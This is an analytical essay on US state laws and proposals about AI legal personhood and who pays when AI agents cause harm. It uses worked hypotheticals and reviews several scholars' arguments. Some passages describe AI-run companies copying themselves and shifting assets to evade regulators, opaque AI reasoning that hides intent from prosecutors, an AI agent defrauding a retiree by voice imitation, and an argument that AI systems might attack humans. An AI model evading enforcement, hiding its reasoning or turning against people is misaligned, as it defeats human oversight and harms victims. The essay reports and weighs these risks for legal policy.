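Claggett introduced the Ohio bill in September 2025. Supporters at the first hearings included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). The last action BillTrack50 records is a third hearing, for opponents and other interested parties, on 13 November 2025. In April 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives still listed the bill as in committee. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

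In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, announced a proposal to ensure that AI isn't considered a person. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that it would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, says it targets people who use AI to carry out crimes. It is still a proposal because the legislature does not meet again until January 2027.

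California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. The law does not concern personhood.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | AI is not a person | AI may not own property or manage a company | Humans remain liable | No hiding behind undercapitalised companies |
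|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Passed in 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Utah | Passed in 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Partly, by removing one defence | No |
| Ohio H.B. 469 | Not passed, likely to lapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Kentucky proposal | Announced in September 2026 | Yes | Not announced | For crimes | Not announced |

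### A company that blames its AI system

Suppose a self-storage company uses an AI agent to manage its accounts. The agent mistakes one customer for another who has stopped paying, and auctions the contents of her unit, worth $30,000. The company refuses to compensate her because the agent made the decision by itself.

In Idaho or Utah, the company could not tell the customer to sue the AI agent, because the agent is not a person. But neither state's AI personhood law makes the company liable. The customer would rely on her contract or on negligence, as she would in a state without such a law. Jake Moffatt overcame Air Canada's chatbot defence under ordinary law of this kind.

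California's law would help her more, because the company could not use the agent's independence as a defence. She would still have to prove her claim, and the company could argue, for example, that she had given it the wrong account number. Under the Ohio bill, the company would be responsible as the owner that employed the agent, perhaps without proof of carelessness.

Companies seldom claim that their AI is a separate person. Stanger and Schneier (2026) collect more typical excuses in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. When the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. In May 2026, Google told a court in Munich that nobody should trust its AI-written search summaries without checking them. The court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing a summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams.

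A ban on AI personhood would not affect either excuse, because neither depends on the AI being a person. Stanger and Schneier instead propose holding companies that build or deploy an automated system liable for its outputs, unless a human adopts an output as their own. That rule would cover Google's summary and the storage company's auction without a provision on personhood.

The Ohio bill might even let companies argue that victims are responsible for their own losses. It assigns responsibility for harm to the "owner or user" who directed or employed the AI, and someone who acts on a chatbot's bad advice has also used it. The legislature's own research office summarises the bill as holding "users of AI systems liable" (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A court would probably reject the argument, but clearer drafting would prevent it.

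### A company with $30,000 and an AI manager

The storage company in that example has money but does not want to pay. Suppose instead that Daniel forms a company with $30,000 to spray farmland by drone. He remains its only owner and lets an AI agent run it. The agent misreads a map and sprays weedkiller on a neighbour's organic vegetables, which costs her $500,000. The company has no insurance, so it cannot cover at least $470,000 of her loss.

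Idaho's and Utah's laws would not help the farmer. Daniel's company is a legal person because it is a company, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. California's law probably would not help her reach Daniel's savings either. His defence is that the company owes the money and he does not, so he has no need to blame the AI. Kentucky's proposal would not help her because it concerns crimes, and nobody has committed one.

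She could argue that Daniel is liable for the agent's mistake, as an employer is for an employee's. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers a founder who hires autonomous AI agents instead of staff, and finds it challenging to hold the founder liable in this way for what the agents do. An employer is normally liable for a wrong the employee has committed, and software that is not a legal person cannot commit a legal wrong.

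The Ohio bill is the only one of these texts that might reach Daniel, and the farmer could try three arguments.

Her best argument is that Daniel is himself an "owner" of the AI system, because he deployed it and has authority over it. Section 1357.06 would then make him directly responsible, and she would not have to pierce the veil. Daniel would reply that the company deployed the agent and he was only acting for the company. His position would be weaker if he had named the agent as manager, because section 1357.04 would void the appointment and leave him as the only person who could have been in charge. But if he had simply approved whatever the agent recommended, there would be no appointment to void.

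She could also try to pierce the veil under section 1357.11, which requires her to prove at least one of three things:

- Someone intentionally undercapitalised the company to evade responsibility for damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
- The owner directly controlled the AI's development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to avoid liability through "layered corporate entities".

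Daniel could answer that $30,000 was all he had, that he hid nothing, and that one company is not a layered structure. The third ground does improve on the usual control test in one respect, because an owner who never instructs the agent has still decided to deploy it. It would work better against a developer that had put each of its agents in a separate subsidiary.

However, the section limits veil piercing and does not clearly create a remedy. Parents and stakeholders have no liability through veil piercing "unless" the claimant proves one of the three grounds, and a court might still apply the ordinary test after that. Claimants could even be worse off, because courts often pierce the veil when an owner has treated the company's bank account as his own, and this is not on Ohio's list. The limit applies only to violations of the bill itself, so a claimant might avoid it by suing for ordinary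 negligence.

Finally, she could rely on a sentence at the end of section 1357.11, which bars anyone from using exemptions in corporate law "to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI systems". A broad reading would abolish limited liability for most accidents involving AI, but a narrow one would apply only to owners who meant to evade responsibility, and Daniel could again argue that he honestly lacked the money.

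Even if one of these arguments succeeded, Daniel might own only a car. The bill does not require companies like his to carry insurance.

Unlike Ohio, Delaware is considering a new kind of company that AI agents could manage, initially as a test, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Markovic reports that a draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. In October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). If both states' proposals became law, a Delaware company with an AI manager might have no valid manager in Ohio, although Ohio's rule might not apply to it at all, because courts usually leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it.

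### The case for prohibition

Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* is the most detailed recent argument against letting AI systems become legal persons. They regard AI-run companies, which they call "machine corporations" or M-corps, as an indirect way for AI systems to gain the same status. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that American companies have gained many of the rights of people over the past few centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI system that controls a company can use all of those rights.

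The argument about liability starts from the fact that nobody can imprison an M-corp. Suppose that illegally dumping waste would earn a company $2 million and carries a 25% chance of a $4 million fine. The expected fine is $1 million, so dumping is profitable on average. A human director would make the same calculation but might refuse because of the risk of prison, whereas an M-corp faces a fine or dissolution at worst.

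Copying makes enforcement harder. Markovic describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows decentralised autonomous organisations, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and creates new ones. Prosecutors who need to prove intent might have to search millions or billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

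This scenario is a prediction. The argument about prison is also stronger for crimes than for accidents, because sending Daniel to prison would not pay for the farmer's vegetables. But Hoel and Aguirre do recognize that laws like Idaho's do not address the problem, since an M-corp is legally an ordinary company.

They therefore want every company that a state charters or allows to operate to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. A national register would give each AI agent an identifier, like a number plate, linked to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. International standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks.

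How much the farmer can recover depends on what "responsible" means. Daniel is already identifiable, and he could switch the agent off. If being responsible means only that regulators can question or prosecute him, she still recovers $30,000. If it means he owes the company's debts, she can pursue his savings, but companies run by AI then lose limited liability. Hoel and Aguirre also acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human, or how far a state can restrict companies formed elsewhere. The first gap is serious because nominee directors already sell this service.

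Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose president is Aguirre, Brakel (2026) makes the point about liability more directly in *Should AIs be people too?* He compares an AI person to a foreign subsidiary, because a firm could create one, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail. He also doubts that penalties would work, because nobody knows whether taking an AI's money or threatening to switch it off would deter it as a fine or prison deters a person.

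The comparison with a subsidiary is apt, but it also shows the limits of a ban on AI personhood. A firm can already use a real subsidiary to shield itself from liability, and the ban would not change that. Brakel is also too optimistic when he writes that companies that create AI systems are currently "on the hook", because a victim usually has to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective.

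Most of the public probably agrees with him. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson objects to legal personality for any manufactured thing. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a reply to a correspondent that she published in May 2026, she argues that anything people can make and copy quickly would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". Whoever could afford the most copies would have the most legal persons working for them. Zucca raises a concrete version of this concern about owners who split a business into many small entities.

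Bryson's objection could also apply to companies, which are cheap to create too. She is consistent on this, because she does not regard corporations as people either. But her objection then supports limits on owning many thinly funded companies, whether AI or humans run them.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of AI personhood think the law needs no new kind of person and perhaps no ban either. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against relying too heavily on the law of agency. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Software does not agree to anything, so an AI agent does not meet this definition despite its name.

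Desai and Riedl fear that if courts treat software as a true agent, they will be drawn toward treating it as a person. Other scholars have already argued that nothing would be gained by denying legal personality to software with significant executive power. Given such arguments, Air Canada's defence was predictable, but Desai and Riedl think courts should not encourage it. They think the real issue is making the companies behind AI agents responsible for their products and services.

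This is persuasive in the case of the storage company, which is known, solvent and in control of its agent. It helps the farmer less, because the agent belongs to Daniel's company, which has only $30,000, and keeping companies responsible does not determine when their owners must pay.

Mukherjee and Chang also oppose AI personhood, but they are less confident about existing law. They argue that human and machine contributions to an act can become impossible to separate. A court may then accept that some human should pay but be unable to decide which one. Ohio's list of possible owners, from the creator of a system to anyone who exercises authority over it, would give the farmer more people to sue but would not establish which of them should bear the loss.

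### What a ban leaves victims without

A ban on AI personhood does not help someone who cannot find a defendant. Suppose an AI agent imitates a grandson's voice over the phone and persuades a retired man to send $40,000. Whoever set up the agent rented its server with stolen card details. The Ohio bill makes the agent's owner responsible, but the victim does not know who that is. A fraudster would also ignore the duty to report serious incidents.

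A register of agents might help him, particularly if server companies had to refuse unregistered agents. Supporters of AI personality sometimes present registration as one of its advantages, but registration does not require personality, and Hoel and Aguirre want a register without AI persons. A ban on AI personality could still discourage registration if legislators came to see any official status for AI as a step toward personhood.

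Leibo and colleagues suggested that an AI agent should hold its own capital, from which victims could collect. Idaho and Utah would probably not allow an agent to own such an account, though a company or trustee could hold the money. Section 1357.05 of Ohio's bill would go further by attributing all assets "associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for it. If a drone company set aside $200,000 for accident victims in an account tied to its agent and then failed, the company's bank might claim the money, and the victims would lose their protected fund. An exception for money held in trust for victims would solve this problem, and liability insurance would avoid it.

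Ohio's ban on AI managers would also rule out Arbel and colleagues' A-corps. Idaho's law probably would not, because the A-corp itself would be the legal person. Without A-corps, someone harmed in Ohio would not benefit from their public register, but would also not face their limited liability and lack of compulsory insurance.

Another objection concerns how AI systems might behave. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law could trap humans and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that each side would gain more from continued trade than from conflict. On this view, bans like Ohio's are dangerous because AI systems without these rights would have nothing to lose by attacking.

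The argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals that property would help them achieve, and it concerns catastrophic conflict more than unpaid debts. Giving AI systems property would also create accounts from which victims could collect, but it would not require those accounts to hold enough to pay them. A legislature that accepted the argument could still make Daniel liable to the farmer for whatever his agent's account could not cover.
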